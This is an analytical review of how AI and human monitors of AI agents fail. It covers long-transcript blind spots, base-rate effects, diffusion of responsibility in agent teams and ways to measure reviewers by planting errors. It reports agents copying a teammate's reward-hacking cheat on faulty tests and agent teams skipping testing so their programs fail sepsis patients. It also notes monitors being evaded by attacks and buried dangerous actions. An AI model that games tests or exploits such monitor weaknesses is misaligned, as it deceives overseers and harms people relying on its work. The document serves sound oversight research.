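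Most of the problem with the bigger batches was that they lacked the results of earlier actions, which had not yet run. When Han and colleagues restored those results, the gap between the catch rate and the false rejection rate in batches of eight grew from 3.5 to 49 percentage points. Input length was not the cause, because the bigger batches contained fewer tokens. A designer looking for fatigue would probably not have checked for missing information.

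Watching for events is also difficult when an agent must decide for itself when to look. *PM-Bench* (2026) tested whether agents remembered to act at a certain time or when something changed in a hidden channel, which they had to check. The best single-agent setup, which had an automatic prompt every 30 minutes, caught 60.4% of the timed tasks but only 15.8% of the hidden-channel tasks. A team of agents made 1,661 checks but caught only 5.0% of the hidden-channel tasks. These figures are averages over whole runs, so they show that monitoring was poor but not that it declined during a run.

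### Rare dangers and false alerts

Several studies report that AI monitors do badly when danger is rare, but they mean something different from the low-prevalence effect in people. They measure precision, the share of alerts that are correct. If p is the share of dangerous cases, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, then

precision = pH ÷ [pH + (1 − p)F]

If a monitor catches 80% of dangerous cases and flags 20% of safe ones, 80% of its alerts are correct when half of all cases are dangerous. Only 7.5% are correct when 2% of cases are dangerous, and only 0.4% when 0.1% are. This drop comes entirely from the change in the mix of cases, because the monitor still judges each case the same way. In the low-prevalence effect, by contrast, the hit rate (the share of dangerous cases caught) also falls as dangerous cases become rarer.

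*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports nearly these figures for one detector, which produced about 12 false alerts for every true one at a prevalence of 2%. The difficulty of the safe cases mattered as much as prevalence. At the same prevalence, precision was 11.7% when the safe cases were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were all chosen to be difficult. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) applied the same formula to GPT-4.1 as a judge of hidden intentions and found that precision collapsed at a prevalence of 5%. These results matter to the people who must check the alerts, but they can't reveal a low-prevalence effect, because the calculations assume that H and F stay fixed as prevalence changes.

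A monitor that judges each action in a separate call, with no record of earlier actions, cannot show the effect during use, because nothing carries over between calls to indicate that danger is rare. Rarity could then affect its verdicts only through its training or instructions. If a monitor's input includes its previous verdicts, however, 200 approvals in a row might lead it to approve the next action, because the record suggests that danger is unlikely or because language models tend to continue a pattern.

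*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) is the closest existing test. It borrows its idea from research on vigilance but does not claim that the mechanism is the same. Three small models repeatedly used a tool that failed at rates from 20% down to 0.01%. When they had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations were longest, at 28 words, when 5% of calls failed, and settled at 17 to 19 words at the three rarest rates. However, word counts do not measure whether the models noticed failures. The tool never failed at the three rarest rates in the main run, so Mao added a second run with guaranteed failures. The models also saw a summary of earlier trials instead of the full history, which limits what they could have learned about how rare failures were.

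### An experiment to separate length, order and rarity

None of these studies tests for a vigilance decrement or a low-prevalence effect in a monitor that makes a long series of decisions. A proper test could use pairs of actions like those Han and colleagues used, one dangerous and one safe but otherwise identical. The monitor would judge each action after a separate copy of the same history, and researchers would change one feature of that history at a time.

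| Feature | What changes before the test action | What stays the same | Human effect it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5,000 or 100,000 tokens of text that needs no decision | No earlier decisions | None |
| Order | 10 or 200 earlier decisions | Total tokens, share of dangerous actions | Vigilance decrement |
| Rarity | 100 or 2 dangerous actions among 200 decisions | Total tokens, number of decisions | Low-prevalence effect |

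Researchers would add neutral text to the histories with fewer decisions so that all histories were the same length. The effect of a dangerous action's position needs a separate test, in which the monitor reads a whole transcript with the action near the start, in the middle or near the end.

Researchers could use hits and false alarms together to tell whether the monitor's sensitivity or its criterion had changed. If the monitor used a stricter criterion for flagging actions after a history with few dangerous ones, its behaviour would show a low-prevalence effect, though not necessarily for the same reason as in people. To test whether the monitor was copying its earlier verdicts, the researchers could remove them from the history but keep the actions and a statement of how many were dangerous. They could also tell the monitor after each decision whether it was right, to see whether feedback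 strengthens the effect as it does in people.

Two more conditions would test the remedies. In one, the monitor would wait an hour before the test action, which should change nothing. In the other, it would restart with a short summary. If the restart restored its performance, the researchers would need to check whether the summary mentioned how rare danger had been, because that mention alone might preserve the effect.

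Detecting a fall in the hit rate from 90% to 80% would take about 200 different dangerous actions in each condition, or fewer if every action appeared in all conditions. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors on constructed transcripts of harmful behaviour, so much of the material may already exist. GovAI adds that the companies publish too little for outsiders to judge how well their monitoring works overall. Publishing hit and false alarm rates by length, order and rarity would partly fix this.

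## Testing diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents

Nobody has yet run that experiment on vigilance and rarity, but researchers have tested diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents by changing its supposed cause and measuring the result. Diffusion of responsibility is the idea, from social psychology, that people feel less obliged to act when others could act instead. It is the usual explanation for the bystander effect, in which a person is less likely to help in an emergency when other people are present.

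### What bystanders do

The research followed the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which 38 neighbours reportedly watched without calling the police. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) tested whether the number of witnesses affects how people respond to an emergency. Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom that carried one voice at a time. The student then heard what seemed to be another participant having a seizure, but was in fact a recording. The main comparison varied only how many other people the student believed were listening.

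| Other listeners | Students tested | Reported the seizure before it ended | Average time to report | Chance that at least one listener would report it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 1 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 4 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column applies Darley and Latané's formula, 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is one person's chance of acting and n is the number of listeners. The formula assumes that listeners act independently. Each student was much less likely to act in a larger group, but the victim's chance of getting help by the end of the seizure was about the same across group sizes. Help would have come later in larger groups. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had responded and nobody in the largest groups had.

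The groups were very small, but the effect on individuals has held up. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found an average effect of −0.35 on a scale close to Cohen's d. Publication bias may have inflated the size of that effect. The later studies that *Bystander Effect* (Barleben and O'Mahony) describes as replications changed the task and the setting, and none was a many-lab study.

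The effect is weaker when the danger is obvious or the bystanders know each other. The magazine The Psychologist reported an experiment in which people saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small, 50% of those who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was large, 44% of those who were alone and 40% of those who had company went to help.

The popular claim that a victim in a crowd will get no help is exaggerated, and later work has questioned the story of the 38 neighbours. *Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander stepped in 91% of the time, and a larger crowd made intervention more likely. Most individuals still did nothing, with an average of four out of 16 helping. The study counted even a calming touch as help, and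 its footage came from nightlife and business districts.

### One agent or nine

*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues) found that teams of AI agents can behave less safely than one agent working alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then investigated why.

In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The program could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. The safety score was the share of sepsis patients that the program treated.

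Srinivasan and colleagues gave a programming task either to a single agent or to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. The manager divided the program into eight modules and gave one to each programmer, and the programmers could not message each other. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models, then did the same with a second task, a news recommender that had to attract views while avoiding misinformation.

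| Model | Sepsis: points by which teams scored lower on safety | Recommender: points by which teams scored lower on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap between teams and single agents on one task and the smallest on the other, so a model's gap on one task is a poor guide to its gap on another. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, teams running Opus 4.1 scored clearly lower on ethics than a single agent, and the gap was smaller for most of the other models. A low safety score can reflect a tradeoff as well as bad work, because a program that treats more patients also overspends more. Faced with this conflict, teams more often sacrificed the patients.

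### Measuring diffusion

To measure diffusion of responsibility, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, whether any had seen it fail patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. If agents saw the harm, it also recorded whether they passed the problem to someone else, explained it away or ignored it. It had to quote evidence for each "yes". Teams running Mythos Preview tested less often than single agents, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to fix what they discovered, even though any of a team's nine agents could have done each of these things.

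The researchers then estimated how much of the gap these behaviours explain. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Adjusting for testing, discovery and fixing reduced the difference to 4 points, so the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap. On the recommender, the same adjustment reduced the difference only from 12 points to 10, and that reduction could be due to chance.

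The 84% is weaker evidence than it looks. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a causal estimate, because they assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the behaviours. Adjusting for testing removed about 6 of the 24 points, adjusting for discovery removed about 2, and adjusting for fixing removed about 13. Fixing is very close to the outcome, since repairing a program usually makes it safer, whatever prompted the repair. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's final score. It was told not to reason backwards from the score, but hiding the score would have been a better safeguard.

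### What closed the gap

Srinivasan and colleagues also changed who was responsible. In one version, the manager named one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work and shared it with every programmer. The table shows the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

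| Arrangement | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | 26 | 2 |
| Safety specification | 15 | 5 |
| Lead and specification | 32 | 9 |
| Group chat | 13 | 4 |
| Single agent, for comparison | 24 | 12 |

The combination was the most reliable remedy, although on the recommender it left teams running Opus 4.6 about 8 points behind a single agent. On the sepsis task, group chat closed nearly the whole gap for Mythos Preview but did nothing for Opus 4.6, so its average effect can be misleading. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either, and neither did requiring them to report concerns to the manager.

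The specification seems to work differently from the lead. Testing, discovery and fixing account for only 6% of the specification's benefit on the sepsis task, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each programmer more cautious within their own module. Its success is therefore not evidence of diffusion.

Asking every agent to watch for trouble can also reduce a team's output. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026), teams of four agents made soup in a video game, sometimes with a saboteur among them. A stronger instruction to identify whoever was causing problems helped against the saboteur that was hardest to deal with, but it cut the output of teams with no saboteur by 37.5%. All the agents ran on the same small model, so the size of the loss may differ for other models.

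### A feeling or a gap in the plan

The safety lead's success fits the human theory, but it has a simpler explanation. Besides responsibility, the lead received the authority to change other agents' work and a job that nobody else had, which was to check the whole system. Unclear assignment causes omissions in any organisation, however responsible its members feel, so the result may come from how the work was assigned and not from a mechanism that agents share with people.

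The two kinds of experiment also differ in whether being in a group changes a participant's task. Darley and Latané's students all heard the same seizure and could respond in the same way, whether or not they believed others were listening. In the sepsis task, a lone agent had to build the whole program, while a programmer in a team had to build one module. Srinivasan and colleagues accept that staying within an assigned module can be sensible, because an agent that takes the initiative outside its task can also do harm.

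The explanation matters when a designer changes the team. If agents respond to the presence of others as people do, each extra agent with the same duty should make the others less likely to act. If the problem is a missing assignment, the number of agents should not matter, and giving one of them the job of testing the whole system should be enough. The following controls would help separate the two explanations.

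| Control | If agents diffuse responsibility as people do | If the assignment is missing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does the whole task, and believes that 0, 1 or 8 others have the same task | Safety falls as the number rises | No change |
| One agent builds the eight modules in separate sessions, and believes that it is alone | Little or no gap | The gap returns |
| One programmer has to test and repair the whole program, with or without a statement that it is responsible for safety | The statement adds a lot | The statement adds little |

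The first two controls are the cleanest, because giving someone a job always implies some responsibility for it. Srinivasan and colleagues named the exact test to run only in instructions that also said every programmer, or the manager, was responsible. Stating only that every programmer was responsible did not work. This suggests that responsibility without a specific job achieves little, but the human account could also explain the failure, because when everyone is responsible, each agent can still leave the work to the others.

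*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) comes closest to the first control. Three models had to find an identifier by linking facts in a log, and the prompt always contained a wrong suggestion. Telling a model that another AI would check its answer changed accuracy by no more than 4 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and material. In the ninth, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98% to 25%. Accuracy dropped more widely when the prompt stated that two checkers had already agreed on the wrong answer. GPT-5.4's accuracy then fell from 100% to 23% on one set of material, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the wrong answer.

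Shehata and Li call this a bystander effect, but giving in to a unanimous wrong answer is conformity, which psychologists study separately. A bystander effect should also grow with the number of bystanders, yet GPT-5.4's accuracy rose again to 37% with five checkers. The study cannot rule out an effect of the number of checkers alone, because it never used several checkers who had expressed no opinion.

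On this evidence, a missing assignment better explains the sepsis result. Heo and colleagues are similarly cautious in their own study. They borrow psychologists' methods for classifying how teams correct a member, but not the categories of human misbehaviour, which they say rest on social and cognitive mechanisms that their agents do not share.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

Bad behaviour can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one faulty test rejected every correct solution. The rules forbade writing code just to pass the tests, but agents could report the fault. In the first experiments, which used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared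 with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid uses research on social norms to explain the spread, which has found that people break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. But the shared record also shows the agent a method that works and what the grader allows, and the agent could use this information without any sense of belonging to a group.

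Vaid's controls suggest that social influence plays only a small part. Showing lone agents a working cheat with no named author raised cheating from 7% to 20%, and attributing it to a teammate whose work had passed made no further difference. When the record presented a cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 86% copied it, compared with 100% when the same cheat came from a teammate. Approval mattered more. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Approval also affected lone agents, 44% of whom cheated after reading only that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. Agents therefore respond to signs of what the grader permits as well as repeating code from their input, but most of this would happen without teammates.

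The results on new problems support the same conclusion. When agents continued in the same conversation, they cheated on a second problem 70% of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat and 32% of the time if they had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Cheating also spread between neighbours in networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. No agents cheated on the networks' second problem.

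A stricter test of the social explanation would be to show agents their teammates' accepted cheats on unrelated problems, using methods that would not help with the current one. If cheating still rose, and rose more than when the same examples came from an automated program, it would matter that they came from teammates. If agents mainly follow examples, a better remedy should be to delete a rejected cheat from the record rather than label it. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats and left them visible, 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. Vaid proposes testing deletion but has not yet done so.

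## Designing and measuring oversight with the findings that survive

A measure needs more evidence when an organisation would lose more if the finding behind it were wrong. An organisation can delete rejected cheats from a team's record without waiting for Vaid's next experiment, because deletion is easy and the organisation can reverse it if it keeps a copy. Ending the review of some agent actions is riskier, because an unchecked harmful action may do permanent damage.

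### Cheap measures and costly ones

| Measure | Cost if the finding is wrong | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Two ten-minute breaks a day | About 4% of working time, until the organisation stops them | A plausible benefit and no sign of harm |
| Rotation between tasks | Lost context at each handover | The same, plus a check for errors after handovers |
| Clearer alerts | Design work, and perhaps a detail that the new alert leaves out | A short trial with dangerous and safe requests |
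| Fewer reviews, to spare tiring reviewers | Harmful actions that run unseen | A measured decline in these reviewers, and the miss rate of whatever approves the rest |

A measure that is easy to adopt becomes risky when other decisions depend on it. A manager who lengthens shifts because reviewers now take breaks is relying on a benefit that nobody has measured.

Some direct evidence supports clearer alerts, though it comes from AI monitors. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports tests of five approval systems that judged actions from text alone. These systems left harm in 14.8% to 18.8% of tasks, compared with 19.7% when nothing needed approval. CAPER, a system that also received a report of each command's effects, reduced this to 6.7%. The text-based systems missed harm that was not visible in the command itself. Human reviewers have the same problem with scripts that look routine, so adding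 a command's effects to the prompt they see is worth testing.

Users bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms, so OpenAI accepted a modest loss of recall (the share of real problems found) in its AI code reviewer.

### Four harmful requests in 400

A plan to review fewer actions needs better evidence, as an invented example shows. A reviewer is responsible for 400 requests a day, four of them harmful and spread evenly. In one design, the reviewer checks all 400. In the other, a program automatically approves 200 and the reviewer checks the other 200 while fresh. On an average day, the program approves 0.4 harmful requests and leaves 3.6 for the reviewer.

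| Catch rate, first half to second half | Caught when reviewing all 400 | Caught when reviewing 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 85% to 75% | 3.2 | 3.06 |
| 95% to 50% | 2.9 | 3.42 |

In the top row, full review catches 3.2 (2 × 0.85 + 2 × 0.75), while the selective design catches 3.06 (3.6 × 0.85). With the steeper fall, the selective design catches more.

If the catch rate is a in the first half and b in the second, and the program lets through m harmful requests, full review catches more when

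2a + 2b > (4 − m)a, or b ÷ a > 1 − m ÷ 2

Here m is 0.4, so full review catches more as long as the second-half rate is more than 80% of the first-half rate. A reviewer who starts at 85% would have to fall below 68% before the selective design caught more. The comparison depends just as much on how many harmful requests the program misses. If it missed only 0.2 a day, the threshold would rise to 90%, and the selective design would catch more even with the mild decline.

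The curves that FALCON and Turan assume cannot decide between full review and the selective design, because neither comes from measurements of people who review agents. In the 1997 mammogram study, the film readers' detection rate fell from 78% to 66%, which is 85% of the higher rate and would favour full review. The rate for Anthropic's testers fell from about 17% to 5%, which would favour the selective design. But at the testers' rates, the reviewer would catch fewer than one of the four harmful requests under either design, and the organisation would do better to change the task or the reviewer.

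### Planting known errors

To measure the curve, an organisation can plant dangerous requests and count how many the reviewer blocks. A planted request must do no damage if the reviewer approves it. In the test with paid testers, the vendor changed only the text of the prompt, so the dangerous command never ran.

Planted requests should appear at random positions, with equal numbers in each half of the session. Which request goes in each position should also be random, because some errors are much harder to find than others. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the available checks did not reveal. People fixed the defect 8% of the time in one of these tasks and 75% in another. If the hard errors happened to come late in a session, reviewers would appear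 to tire when they had not. Anthropic does not report whether it randomised the position of its dangerous prompt.

Each dangerous request also needs a similar-looking safe counterpart, which *Shall We Approve?* calls a "safe twin". For example, a request to delete the only copy of a database could be paired with a request to delete a temporary folder. Without safe twins, a reviewer who blocks everything would get a perfect score. One approval system, TS-Guard, blocked 8.8% of dangerous commands and 8.8% of their twins, so it did not distinguish between them. CAPER blocked 84.3% of the dangerous commands and 1.0% of the twins.

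Review time is worth recording but hard to interpret. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people who dealt with the hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task and those who missed it spent 5.8, though some of the extra time probably went on repairing the code. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. That pattern is a reason to plant more errors, but it does not prove carelessness, since the English mammogram readers also sped up over a session without a clear loss of detection.

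Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for testing whether they catch planted errors. When people in the programming study missed the defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Their heart rate and breathing did not distinguish successes from failures either. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, but mainly for comparing one person's tasks rather than different people.

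A catch rate depends heavily on the size of the planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. A team that planted only large errors would overestimate how well its reviewers catch smaller ones.

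When people plant errors to test oversight, it is easy to forget to include omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting information. An agent might make a similar error by leaving a failed test out of its report. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so some systems may have scored higher because they flag more problems overall, whether real or not.

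### How many errors and how many people

If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. A colleague who catches 35 of 50 may be just as good. Fifty planted errors are enough to identify a reviewer who misses most errors, but too few to rank two competent reviewers.

Comparing two groups of people takes larger numbers. Suppose n reviewers take breaks, another n do not, and the true difference between their average scores is d standard deviations. The standard error of the measured difference, which is its typical error due to chance, is √(2 ÷ n). By the usual convention, a result is significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The measured difference will fall on either side of the true one, so for an 80% chance of a significant result the true difference has to be larger, at 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving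 for n gives

n = 2 × (2.8 ÷ d)²

A study needs 144 people in each group, or about 300 in total, to reliably detect a d of 0.33. With 20 in each group, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 or larger. Testing the same people with and without breaks would require about 72 people if their two scores correlate at 0.5.

The 400-request example needs less than this because it concerns one team's catch rate rather than people in general. The figures below give an 80% chance of a clear answer.

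| Question | Planted errors in each half of the session |
|---|---|
| Does the catch rate fall, if it really goes from 85% to 75%? | About 250 |
| Which design catches more, if it goes from 85% to 75%? | About 430 |
| Which design catches more, if it goes from 95% to 50%? | About 33 |

The organisation can therefore test for a collapse quickly. If each reviewer sees eight planted errors a day, four in each half, four reviewers would reach the 33 needed per half in about two days. Detecting the mild decline would take ten reviewers about 11 days. These calculations treat every planted error as a separate trial, so the team needs many different errors rather than one repeated hundreds of times.

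### How planted errors mislead

Airports have the longest experience with this method. Their X-ray machines project images of bombs, guns and knives into pictures of passengers' bags, and the screener then learns whether the threat was real. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million such images shown to 728 screeners over four years. Screeners who found more of the projected threats were also more likely to catch testers who carried real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that planted errors can measure a skill that matters outside the test.

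Reviewers may learn to spot planted errors because they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners examine images from an airport's system. In about one image in six, the inserted threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to detect by an estimated 6.5 percentage points. Without these flaws, the airport's overall miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. This bias is small, but planted commands could be much easier to recognise, for example if they mention a folder the project does not have. Before the trial, a few reviewers who will not take part could try to tell the planted commands from real ones.

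A language model's approval is not enough to establish that test items are sound. Xu had two leading models check an earlier set of 40 scenarios about leaked data, and both approved all of them. A simple count then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. A monitor could have scored well by using this pattern, and the flaw invalidated three of Xu's findings.

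**Changed behaviour.** Planting dangerous requests makes them more common, which weakens the low-prevalence effect. In the 400-request example, planting eight a day would raise the dangerous share from 1% to about 3%. The measured catch rate would then apply to reviewers who work with planted requests, and the real rate could be lower if the organisation stopped planting them. The organisation should either keep planting at the same rate or vary the rate between weeks to see how much it affects the catch rate.

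Feedback can also change the performance being measured. In the programming study, people fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. Everyone saw their results, so practice may explain part of the gain. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. This comparison involves few people, but it is a reason to space planted errors apart. The organisation can withhold results until a measurement period ends, then give regular scores, which helped some people in vigilance experiments.

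**Punishment.** European rules require extra training for airport screeners whose detection of projected threats falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff by their scores. Such uses need more precise scores. Buser and colleagues measured precision as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. They found that about 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. For decisions that affect an individual, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. If the number of threats is multiplied by k, reliability changes from r to

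kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

By this formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes about 170 threats, and reaching 0.9 takes nearly 400. A reviewer who saw eight planted requests a day would need about 50 working days to reach 0.9, assuming reviewers differ as much as screeners do.

Even a precise score can do harm if staff expect managers to use it against them. An organisation that wants to learn whether its prompts or shifts are at fault needs only team averages. It can promise in advance not to use individual results for discipline.

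A reviewer with a target for catching planted errors may simply block more. The airport system recorded only hits and misses, so it could not detect this. Scoring the safe twins as well removes most of the incentive, but reviewers can still memorise the planted items or warn one another. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least a tenth of its threat images every year. Tests can also fail because someone gives them away. The US Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (2006) investigated whether anyone had compromised covert tests at San Francisco International Airport. The people who plant errors should therefore not work for the team they are testing.

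### The same measurements for an AI monitor

An organisation can test an AI monitor on thousands of cases in an afternoon, without the resentment that surveillance can cause in human reviewers. As with human reviewers, the tests use pairs of dangerous actions and closely matched safe ones. The organisation should place each pair in transcripts of different lengths, at different positions, and with different proportions of dangerous actions.

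The length of a transcript and the position of a dangerous action within it can interact. When Martin and Roger put 500,000 tokens of harmless activity before a dangerous sequence and 100,000 after it, a monitor without extended reasoning caught only 5% of cases. With extended reasoning, Opus 4.6's detection rate fell much less. Judging the transcript at several points during the run also helped, because the dangerous action was sometimes recent when the monitor judged it. Martin and Roger adjusted their prompts to keep false alarms below 2% on clean transcripts, but did not measure the false alarm rate precisely. A test needs to measure both detection and false alarm rates at every length, because long transcripts can also make monitors too suspicious, as Yang and colleagues found.

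A monitor can learn the share of actions that are dangerous (the base rate) from its prompt or from the other items it judges. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) tested both sources on models that screened research papers for relevance to a review.

| Change to the prompt | Decisions changed, Llama-3.3-70B | Decisions changed, GPT-5-mini |
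|---|---|---|
| True share of relevant papers stated | 0.9–2.3% | 0.5–6.3% |
| 20 papers judged together instead of one | 5.6–26.7% | 1.3–14.0% |

When Llama judged papers together, it accepted more of them in the four reviews where relevant papers were rare, and far fewer in the one review where about half were relevant. The model may have tended to accept a moderate share of every batch. A monitor that did the same would flag too many actions when danger was rare, the opposite of what people do. But one balanced review is not enough to establish the pattern.

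A stated base rate can matter when the prompt also states the consequences of errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked figures that another AI had extracted from company accounts. The prompt gave the error rate and said that each check would use up three minutes and each missed error ten hours. The model checked more as the stated error rate rose. The models that Hida and colleagues tested were not given such figures and could not choose how much to check, which may explain the difference. A designer should therefore test the exact prompt that the monitor will use.

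Neighbouring items can change a verdict even when the base rate stays the same. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had small open models judge 2,000 items in random batches of 25. A new random arrangement changed 11% to 22% of decisions about harmful comments and students' answers, but overall accuracy barely moved, so an accuracy score would have hidden the problem. Somewhat larger models changed 6% to 15% of their decisions. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time. As a baseline, they also measured how many decisions changed when they reworded the instructions and renamed the items' labels. Any test of a monitor needs a similar baseline.

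The organisation should repeat the whole set of tests whenever the monitor's model or prompt changes, including the cases that the old version passed. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that got past Claude Code's classifier, Anthropic strengthened the classifier. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed. It also missed about 2% of those the old one had caught, which a retest limited to past failures would not have shown.

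### What developers have published

A few measurements of agent reviewers appeared in 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI monitor in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The monitor judges any action that would take the agent outside the restricted area where it normally works.

| Reviewer | Dangerous cases caught | Safe cases blocked |
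|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid testers | 13.6% | Not published |
| Claude Code's classifier, same commands | 89% | Not published for this test |
| Codex Auto-review, agent oversteps its task | 90.3% | At most about 0.9% |
| Codex Auto-review, agent follows planted instructions | 99.3% | At most about 0.9% |
| CAPER | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Each developer chose its own dangerous cases, so these rows are not a ranking. OpenAI's catch rates come from synthetic cases, while its 0.9% is the share of real requests that users had approved and Auto-review denied. Some of those users may have approved something harmful, so not every denial was a false alarm. Invented dangers may be easier to recognise than real ones, which would make the monitor look better at telling dangerous requests from safe ones. CAPER's figures avoid this problem because each dangerous command is matched with a safe one. Trębacz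 and colleagues add that testers misled Auto-review, and that it is not a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

Of these developers, only Anthropic reports how its results changed over a session, and none reports both hits and false alarms for human reviewers at different points in a session. The 400-request question therefore remains unanswered for people who approve agents' actions.

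In a comparison published by Anthropic, testers blocked only six (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that its classifier missed, although they blocked 13.6% overall. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been hard for people too. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A specialist who knows the system might add more than a tester clicking through prompts, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An organisation that follows this advice should plant errors among those changes, chosen from cases its AI monitor is known to miss.
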